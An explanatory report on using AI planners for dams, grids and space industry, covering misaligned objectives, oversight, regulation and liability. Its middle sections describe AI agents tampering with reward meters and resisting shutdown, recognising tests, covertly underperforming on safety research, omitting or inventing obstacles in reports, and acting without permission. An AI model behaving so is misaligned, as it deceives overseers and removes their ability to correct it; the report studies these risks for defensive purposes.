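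A working group of the United Nations committee on outer space is drafting principles for the use of space resources and is due to finish in 2027. The committee works by consensus, so any member can block a text, and the principles would be recommendations. They will probably deal with mines on the Moon, which several countries hope to have within decades, but they could also affect later projects elsewhere. For example, if they don't limit the share of a celestial body that one operator may remove, the first company to reach Mercury could argue that no limit exists.

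### Could the first to arrive outgrow everyone else?

Very little of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so some writers worry that the first country or company to build a self-expanding industry in space could outgrow the rest of the world combined without conquering anyone.

How much a head start matters depends on the doubling time. Suppose two rivals start identical projects on Mercury five years apart. If both double every eight months, the leader will be about 200 times as large as the follower for as long as the material lasts, and will get more than 99% of it. If both double every five years, the leader will be only twice as large and will get about two thirds. A five-year lead is therefore decisive only if growth is close to the pace in Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year timetable.

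Satellites offer a modest precedent for one company gaining a large lead in space. SpaceX developed reusable rockets years before its competitors, and by March 2026 it operated about 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 satellites in orbit. Amazon has had to buy launches from SpaceX to catch up. But SpaceX still buys chips from other companies and needs licences from governments, and its lead has not let it outgrow the American economy.

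A lead in space might not last. A rival could copy the technology or steal the designs, and would avoid the leader's mistakes. In its first years, the project would depend on launches and spare parts from Earth, where other governments could use sanctions or force to stop it. They would have time to react, because 20 years into Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the machines would have used far less than a thousandth of Mercury. The leader would also have to turn its energy into something that mattered on Earth, such as computing or weapons.

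These replies are strongest against a slow project that everyone can see. They are weaker if the leader already has the most powerful military on Earth, or if other governments don't take the project seriously while it is small. That mistake is easy to make when growth is exponential. With a doubling time of eight months, a project that has used 1% of Mercury would use the rest in less than five years.

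### Rules that travel with the machines

A treaty could divide the material in advance, but somebody would have to enforce it far from Earth's courts. Forethought has proposed that the AI on each probe follow rules that countries agreed on before launch, and refuse orders to break them, even from its owner.

Building a treaty's limits into the probes could work better than ordinary arms control in one respect, because inspectors could examine the probes before launch instead of following them. For example, if ten countries each had a right to a tenth of Mercury, every mining machine could keep a record of how much its country had taken and stop at the limit. Each machine could also be restricted to building machines with the same rule, so the treaty would still apply as the industry grew.

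Inspection would be the first difficulty. Researchers cannot yet look inside a large AI model and prove how it will behave in every situation, and a country might hide an instruction in it that took effect only years later. Simpler software that only enforced the limit would be easier to check, such as software in a separate device that cut the power to a launcher after a certain number of tonnes. But machines that can build a launcher can also build one without the device, so inspectors would still have to trust the AI that controls the factories.

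Every country able to reach Mercury would have to take part as well. A single unrestricted probe with a doubling time of eight months could overtake a much larger group of machines that had stopped at their limits. The other countries would need permission to defend their shares, which would mean sending armed machines that decide for themselves who has broken the treaty. A faulty sensor could then start a fight before anyone on Earth knew about it.

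Changing the rules would be harder still. If people on Earth could send new rules by radio, anyone who stole the authorization codes could take over every probe at once. The treaty could require most of its members to approve a change, each with its own code, which would make theft harder but would also let a group of countries block a necessary correction. If nobody could send new rules, any mistake in the original text would be permanent. People could at least send another spacecraft to deal with a problem on Mercury, but even a warning would take years to reach a probe on its way to another star. By then, the probe might have built thousands of others that followed the same mistaken rule.

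## What if the planner pursues the wrong goal?

An AI planner can pursue the wrong goal even when it is managing a single dam. A probe that carried a mistaken rule to another star would be an extreme case. The planner's owner may have given it a poor instruction, which it followed. It may also have picked up aims during training that its developers never intended, in which case even a perfect instruction might not help.

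### The cheapest dam

Suppose a utility asks an AI planner to design a hydroelectric dam and keep the utility's costs over 40 years as low as possible. The dam could generate 2 million megawatt-hours a year if it used all the water in the river. The riverbed below it would then be dry for months at a time, and a town there would lose fishing and well water worth $15 million a year. Leaving a tenth of the water in the river would prevent this, but the utility would have to spend $10 million a year to buy 200,000 megawatt-hours elsewhere.

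About once every 40 years, a drought would leave the region 100 megawatts short for 500 hours. If each missing megawatt-hour costs people $10,000, the blackouts would cost $500 million. A backup gas plant would prevent them for $8 million a year.

| Cost over 40 years, without discounting | Cheapest for the utility | With river flow and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |
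| Replacement electricity | none | $400 million |
| Backup plant | none | $320 million |
| Utility's total | $2,000 million | $2,720 million |
| Town's losses | $600 million | none |
| Expected blackout losses | $500 million | none |
| Everyone's total | $3,100 million | $2,720 million |

The planner chooses the first design, which saves the utility $720 million and costs everyone else $1.1 billion. Its arithmetic is correct. A more capable planner could do more harm, because it would find more ways to move costs off the utility's books. For example, if the reservoir will need $300 million of dredging in year 41, a planner that counts only 40 years of costs would leave that out.

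The utility could correct the objective by putting a price on the damage or by setting a limit, and the two can lead to different plans. If the government fined the utility $8 million a year for drying out the river, the planner would still dry it out, because the water is worth $10 million. A required minimum flow would prevent that, but someone has to know that the river needs one. Asking the people downstream would probably improve this plan more than using a better optimiser.

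### Aims that nobody chose

Anyone who reads the utility's objective can see that it leaves out the town. Misalignment is harder to find because the AI pursues something other than its written objective.

A wrong goal can arise from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards an AI for some behaviour to make that behaviour more frequent. Suppose reviewers reward an agent for good progress reports. The agent might learn to finish projects or to please reviewers, and both earn the same reward as long as the projects go well. But if a foundation cracks and the reviewers haven't noticed, an agent that learned to please them might leave the crack out of its report.

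*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that some agents would have a strong incentive to escape human control. It covers long-term planning agents, which choose between plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. Taken literally, that definition includes a capacity expansion model, but such a model can only choose how many megawatts to build. The paper's warning is about agents that plan far better than people do and can act in the wider world.

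Michael Cohen explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. Applied to an agent that runs a dam and earns a reward for every megawatt-hour on the meter, it goes like this:

1. The agent understands its surroundings at least as well as people do, so it can work out that its reward comes from a number that the meter sends to a computer.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs. It therefore has a reason to test whether the reward depends on the electricity or only on the number.
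3. It does not rule out in advance that changing the number would bring a high reward, and trying this is not very costly.
4. If the change works, the agent can get the most reward by setting the number to its maximum and keeping it there.
5. People would repair the meter or switch the agent off. If the agent is able to stop them, it has a reason to do so.

Cohen added that the risk of interruption would never fall to zero, and that the agent could always use the energy from another power station to reduce it a little further. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

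An agent that plans further ahead has much more reason to prevent people from correcting it. Say an agent earns one point a year for 40 years, and each year there is a 2% chance that people correct it and the points stop. It can expect about 27 points. If it prevented any correction, it would get 40, which is 47% more. An agent that counted only today's reward would gain only about 0.005% by preventing a correction.

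The third step is the easiest to doubt. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and that nobody knows why people differ from a reward-maximising agent in this way. An AI that learned mostly from human writing might also refuse. In 2024 Cohen described language models as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. That is less reassuring now because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did then.

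### Tests that the agent can recognise

Developers would normally test an agent before letting it run a dam, but they cannot safely give it a real opportunity to take control, because it might succeed. They could instead give it a fake opportunity, such as a simulated control room, and see what it does. Cohen expects this to work until an agent is clever enough to recognise the test, after which it would behave well until people put it in charge of something real. Years of good results from weaker agents would be little evidence of how that agent would behave once in charge.

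Companies have cheated on tests in the same way. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

This part of the argument looks stronger than it did in 2024. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that unchanged scores on safety tests are therefore bad news, because the tests are becoming less reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says one limitation of its assessment is that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

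Because they thought tests were unlikely to reveal the danger, Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build such agents and require developers to report on their work. In the interview, Cohen suggested using a list of dangerous capabilities and the amount of computing used in training to decide which systems the ban covers. The ban would exempt AI that purely imitates people, and governments would relax it once researchers could show that an agent was safe. Cohen admitted that the ban would also stop some harmless systems.

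Governments have not adopted the ban, and companies have continued to build agents that can handle longer tasks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, quotes the proposal but advises only great caution.

### Why control of power and factories matters

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. How intelligent an AI would have to be for this to happen depends on what people have already connected it to. An AI that can only write text needs people to repair and power its computers, but one that runs the power stations, chip factories and repair robots needs much less human help.

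An AI without robots can still get people to act for it. Osogami mentions a woman who lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated pictures and news articles to convince her that she was dating an actor. But persuasion takes time, and unlike a robot that the AI controls, any of the people involved might refuse or call the police.

An AI that controls essential services is also harder to switch off. If it balances supply and demand on the grid, turning it off could black out hospitals, unless the operators have kept another way to run the grid and practised using it. They would also have to act fast. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot in September 2026. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours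 later. In that time, a dispatch program that runs every five minutes would send out about 30 more sets of instructions.

Rapid growth would make late corrections more expensive. If automated industry doubled every year and people took five years to notice that its planner had the wrong goal, about 97% of the machinery would have been built after the mistake. That machinery could be well built but of the wrong kind and in the wrong places.

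Owners can take cheap precautions, such as putting the agent's computers on a circuit that the agent does not control, so that a person can always cut the power.

### Planners with less freedom

The simplest way to limit the danger is to restrict the AI to giving advice. It could design a dam, for example, and engineers would check the design with their own software before construction begins. A biased AI could still steer them by leaving out good alternatives, but the engineers would have time to look for some. This approach works well for dams but badly for dispatch, the scheduling of power plants' output, because the plan changes every five minutes and nobody can study each new version in that time.

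Much of the work doesn't need a general-purpose AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out that narrow systems, such as those that predict protein structures, probably lack the broad knowledge they would need to escape control. A model that only estimates power flows is narrow in the same sense, so although it can give a wrong answer, it can't plan how to get around the engineers who use it.

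The same paper proposes a more general system called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. Engineers could ask it how likely a flood is to overtop a proposed dam, and it would answer without trying to influence whether the dam was built. It could also check another agent's plans and block any with too high a chance of serious harm. However, someone could turn it into a planner by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

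Cohen has proposed keeping an agent's tasks short. The agent would work with one person in a sealed room and seek only the reward it could receive before the door opened. By the time anyone outside used its advice, it could receive no more reward. But if the task were to design a dam, the person would have to score the design decades before anyone knew how well it worked. The agent would then try to produce a design that looked good when it was scored, so it would again be pursuing a poor objective.

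Cohen also considers AI that imitates people much safer than reinforcement learners, because even a very good imitator would be only about as competent as the people it copied. This also limits its usefulness, since an AI that faithfully imitated past dam builders would presumably repeat their 75% cost overruns.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before it has to consult a person. If there were good evidence that taking 99 actions in a row carried a very low risk, a regulator could allow 100. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and the evidence for it. Osogami thinks this would work better than rules based on the computing used in training, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because agents now get much of their ability from computing done while they work.

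Limiting the number of actions an agent can take suits software better than dams. An agent that adjusted a grid every five minutes would reach 1,000 actions in three and a half days, but an order to close a dam's gates and flood a valley is a single action. Osogami accepts that the number of actions does not directly measure risk, and would set different limits for different kinds of agent. For energy projects, limits on how much money an agent can commit, or on how long its decisions would take to undo, might work better. None of these limits would expose an agent that behaved well until it had enough freedom to do something else, because it would pass every shorter test.

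### Are current agents too erratic to scheme?

Current agents may not be consistent enough to pursue a hidden aim for years. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers presented evidence that AI errors become less consistent as tasks get harder. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) reports that they expect future AI to cause industrial accidents through unpredictable mistakes more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

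Engineers can catch scattered errors more easily than systematic ones. Suppose a dam's spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past it, has to handle 10,000 cubic metres a second, and engineers ask an AI five times for that figure. If it answers 8,000 every time, the error is systematic, and the identical answers would look reliable. If it answers 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000, the errors are scattered. These answers are further off on average, but anyone who saw all five would know that something was wrong.

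Kinne accepts the measurements but not the conclusion that organisations should worry mainly about accidents. The method needs tasks with a known correct answer, so it cannot show whether an AI keeps an accurate view of reality during long, open-ended work such as designing a dam. The results are a reason to doubt that today's agents are secretly carrying out 40-year plans, but they are weak evidence about future agents that can keep to a plan for longer.

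### Can an owner trust the progress reports?

An agent can mislead a project's owner without having a secret plan. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

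On a dam project, the missing file might be the survey of the rock under the foundation. An agent could assume typical rock, finish the calculations and report that the foundation design was complete. The owner should ask the agent to list missing data, failed steps and assumptions in every report, and have someone compare the list with the agent's log. Asking does help, as OpenAI found when extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced the omissions.

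Spot checks would also help. If an agent left ten obstacles out of its reports and an auditor checked a random fifth of its tasks, the auditor would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. About eight would still be hidden, but the owner would know to look for them.

Agents can also invent obstacles. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions during AI safety research and reported problems that didn't exist or that it had caused. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their results from matched coding tasks, in which the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as improving AI's capabilities. OpenAI's monitoring software missed the behaviour in most of the sessions where staff noticed it. Marcus Williams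 of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

The experiment did not involve energy projects, so it cannot show how often this would happen on one. But an agent with doubts about moving a town to make way for a reservoir might slow the work down without saying why. Delays are so common on large projects that the owner might not suspect anything. An agent that openly refused would be much easier to manage. If an agent says a permit or software fault is holding up the work, someone else should confirm it.

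A third problem is agents that go ahead without permission. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after tests found that the model sometimes continued without asking the user and did not accurately report what it had done. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. An owner needs persistence as well as obedience to limits, since some of the agents in the simulated shops gave up after a few bad months. Enforcing a spending limit at the bank would be safer than relying on an instruction to the agent, because a persistent agent then could not order a $5 million transformer by itself.

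Outside reviews of AI companies offer limited reassurance. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers, who work for METR, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

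That kind of assurance lasts a project owner only until the next upgrade. If a supplier replaced its model twice a year, a ten-year project would use about 20 models, and the owner could learn little about the last from a review of the first. The METR review also concerned catastrophes, so an agent could pass a similar review and still fail to report that a rock survey was missing. The owner could keep a set of old project files with known problems and check whether each new model reports them.

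### Errors in concrete

The cost of a wrong goal depends heavily on when someone notices it. In a draft, a spillway that is too small is a number in a file. In year 15, it is part of a working dam, with a full reservoir behind it and people living below. These illustrative figures are for a $2 billion dam:

| When someone finds the error | What the owner can still change | Cost of correcting it |
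|---|---|---|
| Draft, year 1 | Everything, including whether to build | $0.2 million |
| Permits, year 4 | Site and design, after new consultation | $5 million and a year's delay |
| Construction, year 9 | Parts that nobody has built yet | $150 million |
| Operation, year 15 | Operating rules, repairs and additions | $600 million |
| End of licence, year 50 | Whether to keep the dam | $1 billion to remove it |

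With these figures, a $2 million independent review of the draft is worth paying for if it has more than about a 1-in-300 chance of catching an error that would otherwise emerge in year 15. Real corrections can cost even more. Oroville Dam in California opened in 1968, and in 2017 floodwater badly damaged its spillways. About 188,000 people had to leave their homes, and the repairs cost about $1.1 billion. Investigators blamed weaknesses in the original design and construction, among other causes.

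Some losses are permanent. Removing a dam does not bring back a species that died out when the river dried up, and the people of a flooded town will have made their lives elsewhere.

Building in stages lets a developer correct mistakes before spending the whole budget. A developer who plans ten solar farms at $200 million each and discovers a mistake after the second has spent $400 million and can change the other eight. A $2 billion dam produces almost nothing until it is nearly complete, so its owner may discover the same mistake only after spending the full amount. A cost-minimising planner that assumes its forecasts are correct will not count this flexibility as an advantage of the solar farms.

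An AI can safely have more freedom where people can quickly undo its decisions. It could adjust how much water passes through a dam's turbines, within fixed limits that control flooding and protect the river downstream, because operators can reverse a bad setting in minutes. It can't safely have as much freedom to choose the dam's site, even if it is equally good at both jobs, because that decision is very hard to reverse once the dam is built.

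The owner should also check that the planner has not made itself hard to replace. A misaligned planner would have a reason to choose equipment that only its software could operate. A planner that only minimised cost might choose the same equipment, because manual controls and trained operators cost money every year and rarely seem necessary. Either way, the owner might discover during a flood that nobody can open the gates without the planner's software. Adding manual controls to a draft plan is cheap, but adding them in year 15 could require shutting down the dam.

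## Who can approve, change or stop an AI's plan?

Manual controls on a dam are useful only if somebody has the authority to use them and remembers how. On a grid project, many bodies share the authority to intervene and can use it at different times. Using an AI planner adds the company that supplies the model, which can also change what the planner does.

### Seven points of control

These are the usual holders for a large American transmission project:

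| Point of control | What the holder can do | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Decide what counts as a cost and which limits apply | Legislature and state regulator for legal limits; utility or grid operator for the rest |
| Data | Supply, correct or withhold inputs | Utility, grid operator and developers |
| Model | Train, update, restrict or withdraw it | AI company or other software supplier |
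| Approval | Accept the plan, reject it or send it back | Grid operator's board, state regulators and land agencies |
| Money | Release or refuse funds | Lenders, and the regulators who set customers' rates |
| Switches | Connect or disconnect equipment | Control rooms of the utility and grid operator |
| Shutdown | Order equipment or the AI to stop | Grid operator in an emergency; regulators and courts at other times |

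In China, central government ministries set targets and approve the largest projects, while state-owned grid companies control most of the rest.

Whoever sets the AI's objective has a great deal of power, which others may not notice. Suppose customers want 1,000 kilowatt-hours and the grid can supply only 800. In Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*, the economist Zhang Shuwei says that choosing who loses the other 200 is a value judgement, and that AI does not change this. A program that minimises lost revenue would cut off the customers who pay least, while one that minimises harm would spare hospitals. Someone chooses the objective long before the shortage, so an official who first sees the plan when asked to approve it has had no part in the main decision.

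A project becomes harder to stop as construction proceeds. In 2020 a federal judge cancelled the Dakota Access oil pipeline's permit to cross under a reservoir, because the government's environmental review was inadequate, and ordered the pipeline emptied. The pipeline had already carried oil for three years, and it kept operating after an appeals court overturned the order to empty it.

People with no formal role can sometimes stop a project if they act early, even without understanding the models behind it. The magazine Resources cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of potential investment in American data centres.

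### What American rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the American grid, and the federal regulator FERC approves them. A utility that breaks one can face fines of more than $1 million a day.

PER-003 requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. TOP-001 makes the transmission operator responsible for keeping its part of the grid reliable. An AI cannot take over either responsibility, but the standards don't require a person to choose every action, so CAISO's program can still send new instructions every five minutes.

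The planning standard TPL-001 requires a yearly study of whether the future grid could withstand the loss of important equipment, and a plan to correct any weakness. A utility could have an AI agent prepare both, but the utility would remain responsible for the result.

NERC's cybersecurity standards deal with suppliers more directly. They require a utility to be able to cut off a supplier's remote access to the more important control systems. The standards mainly cover systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. That includes a program that operates switches but not an AI that chooses where to build power lines, even though the effects of its mistakes could last 50 years. The 15-minute limit makes sense for cyberattacks, but it leaves long-term planning systems largely outside the strictest rules.

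In 2024, NERC also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. It is guidance, so utilities can ignore it, and it treats AI mainly as an aid to operators.

FERC has more control over how utilities plan than over what they build. In 2024 it ordered them to plan at least 20 years ahead, consider at least three scenarios and repeat the process every five years. State authorities usually decide whether a particular transmission line can be built.

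An older FERC order, from 2007, may matter more for AI because it requires utilities to disclose enough about their methods and data for outsiders to replicate their planning studies. A utility that uses an ordinary optimiser can publish the equations and inputs. If an AI agent decided which options the optimiser considered, and the supplier has since replaced the agent's model, an outsider may be unable to repeat the study. The utility would at least need to record every option the agent removed and why.

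### Europe's rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act applies most of its duties to systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that European safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

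A system on the market before the deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A grid operator that installed one in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years, though frequent upgrades would make that harder.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the high-risk category for infrastructure as narrow. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on draft guidelines, gives examples:

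| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | No |
| Warns the control room of likely outages | No |
| Forecasts demand | No |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand | No |

The two anomaly detectors could easily be the same product. The imbalance forecaster is also a doubtful case, since the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. Under the amended Act, AI that only optimises performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A court might well decide that a forecaster that could cause a blackout falls within that exception.

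An AI that chose the site of a dam would probably fall outside the category, because the Act refers to the management and operation of infrastructure. The Act's duties would then apply to some decisions that operators can reverse in minutes, but not to the choice of a dam site, which could expose a town to flooding.

*Article 14 human oversight* requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system can interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. A "stop" button can meet the last requirement, but for an AI that balances a grid, a safe state means something else has taken over the balancing.

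The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

### Who pays for a mistake?

In China, uncertainty about blame seems to limit what AI may do. Gao Hongchao, a scientist on a national research project on virtual power plants, told Eco-Business that current law cannot assign responsibility for AI's errors. Gao said a grid that puts reliability first therefore cannot make full use of AI in dispatch, and that AI mostly helps people make decisions. The 2025 plan from the NDRC and National Energy Administration lists "black-box algorithms" among the technical obstacles but has no rule on liability.

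This is one expert's explanation, and there are others. Most Chinese power trading uses monthly or annual contracts, so an AI that reacts within minutes is less useful there than it would be in Texas. The same government plan encourages AI agents to repair equipment without waiting for a decision, even though liability for repairs is just as unclear.

American utilities have a clearer reason to be careful, because a state regulator can refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending it finds imprudent, leaving shareholders to pay. Software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees, so a utility that paid $2 million a year for a planner and built a $300 million line in the wrong place might recover only $2 million from the supplier. The supplier would have little financial reason to prevent the rest of the loss.

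A new European directive on product liability covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defective AI can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. It does not cover damage to property used only for business, so a utility with a badly designed substation would have to rely on its contract.

Unclear liability can also lead to unfair blame. If an engineer has ten minutes to approve an AI's recommendation, the engineer's signature is on the document when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The company can cite the engineer's approval as a safeguard, even if the engineer had no realistic chance of finding the error.

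### Can people check what they sign?

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems. When it failed to alert them, they noticed 59% of the problems, while students with the same instruments and no computer noticed 97%. When it gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

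Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

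Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. Unlike the students and radiologists, grid engineers may have weeks to consider a plan and can run their own simulations, so these percentages are not estimates of how often engineers would miss an error.

Engineers lose those advantages if they have too much to check. Some of PJM's applications run to 6,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one would take 200 hours to read, or five working weeks. If all 715 projects that qualified for study had applications that long, one person would need more than 70 years to read them. An AI that produced hundreds of alternative plans would create a similar problem for whoever had to approve one.

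Busy reviewers will read a summary instead of the full plan. If the AI that made the plan also wrote the summary, the summary may leave out problems the AI overlooked or obstacles it failed to report. Adding reviewers does not fix this if they all read the same summary. Two people who each miss 20% of errors independently will both miss only 4%, but neither will catch an error that the summary omits.

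Reviewers may also lose the skill to check an AI's plans. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall.

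The risk could be greater in grid planning, because planners get less practice. A doctor may perform hundreds of colonoscopies a year, while an engineer may help plan only a few major transmission lines in a career. An engineer who has only reviewed an AI's plans might not recognize a bad one.

### Making approval a real test

The simplest change is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. For a power line, engineers could record a rough cost and a preferred route, then investigate any large difference from the AI's plan. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as making people decide first reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People disliked the most effective measures, so a utility in a hurry would be tempted to drop them.

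A second model can help if it is independent. Running different software on the same inputs will catch errors in the calculation, but a bad fuel forecast will distort both models' results. The reviewer should have different people prepare the most important assumptions for the second model.

Reviewers should also ask for plans that differ greatly from the cheapest one but cost almost the same. In the earlier example of a region choosing between gas and solar, the cheapest plan at a gas price of $23 per megawatt-hour includes 2 gigawatts of solar and costs about $280.7 million a year. A plan with no solar costs $281.5 million a year, less than 0.3% more. An official who saw only the first plan might think there was no real choice to make. With both plans, the official could choose on other grounds, such as air pollution or land use.

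Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A utility could similarly plant errors in some plans, tell reviewers that it does this, and record how many they find. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%. That record would be much better evidence of human oversight than a signature on every page. The planted errors would have to include missing options as well as wrong numbers, and someone would have to correct them all before construction.

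Approval in stages gives people more than one chance to object. A regulator could approve the objective and the list of permitted technologies before the AI starts, then a shortlist of options, and finally the detailed design. Lenders could release money for a rock survey but hold back the construction loan until an independent engineer had read the results. Staged approval would slow projects down, so it makes most sense for dams and long transmission lines, where late corrections are expensive. For a small solar farm, the extra hearings could easily cost more than the mistakes they prevented.

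Grid operators already have a good model for falling back to manual control. NERC's standard EOP-008 requires them to have a plan for losing their main control centre, get backup arrangements fully working within two hours and test them every year. Utilities could hold a similar drill for AI by running dispatch without it for a few hours. Planners could do one real study a year by hand, which would also keep up the skills they need to review the AI's work.

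All these measures assume that the decision to use an AI was reasonable. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by a researcher named Green for institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate an AI system and get democratic approval for it. A state regulator could apply this by asking a utility, before it uses an AI planner, to show that its engineers can find the planner's errors. The engineers' approval will not make the plans safer if they cannot find those errors.

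### When the supplier can change the planner

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much a supplier's control can matter. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company demanded assurances that the government would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions.

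In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says they also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The designations rested on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

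The California court ruled for Anthropic in August. It called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The appeals court's reasoning matters to anyone who rents an AI. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that Anthropic's having trained the model and being able in theory to send updates was enough to uphold the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government did not have to show malice. The law covers a supplier's potential to deny, disrupt or limit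 functions that the government considers necessary.

An Anthropic executive had also raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military mission. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the court's finding that this raised doubts about whether the supplier would disable its software. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

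The judges disagreed about the law, but a utility would depend on its supplier in the same way whichever of them was right. Henderson's distinction is still useful in practice. If a supplier announces in advance that its model will not help with a certain task, a utility can use something else, but it can't prepare for a change that nobody tells it about. For example, an update halfway through a public hearing might change how an AI planner ranks routes, and the regulator could then approve a plan that the new version would not recommend.

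The government can also bar contractors from using an AI supplier's models for federal work. A utility that sells power to a military base may count as a federal contractor, and might have to stop using a banned model for that work even if the model had caused no problems. The appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". A utility could therefore wait months for a ruling while its planning work is interrupted.

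A good contract would let the utility keep one version of the model until the regulator had decided on the plan, and require the supplier to give notice of any update. The utility should store its data, assumptions and results in formats that other software can read, and occasionally run a study with a second supplier's model to check that it can switch. It could also run a copy of the model on its own computers. The supplier could not then update or withdraw that copy, but any influence it had on the model during training would remain.

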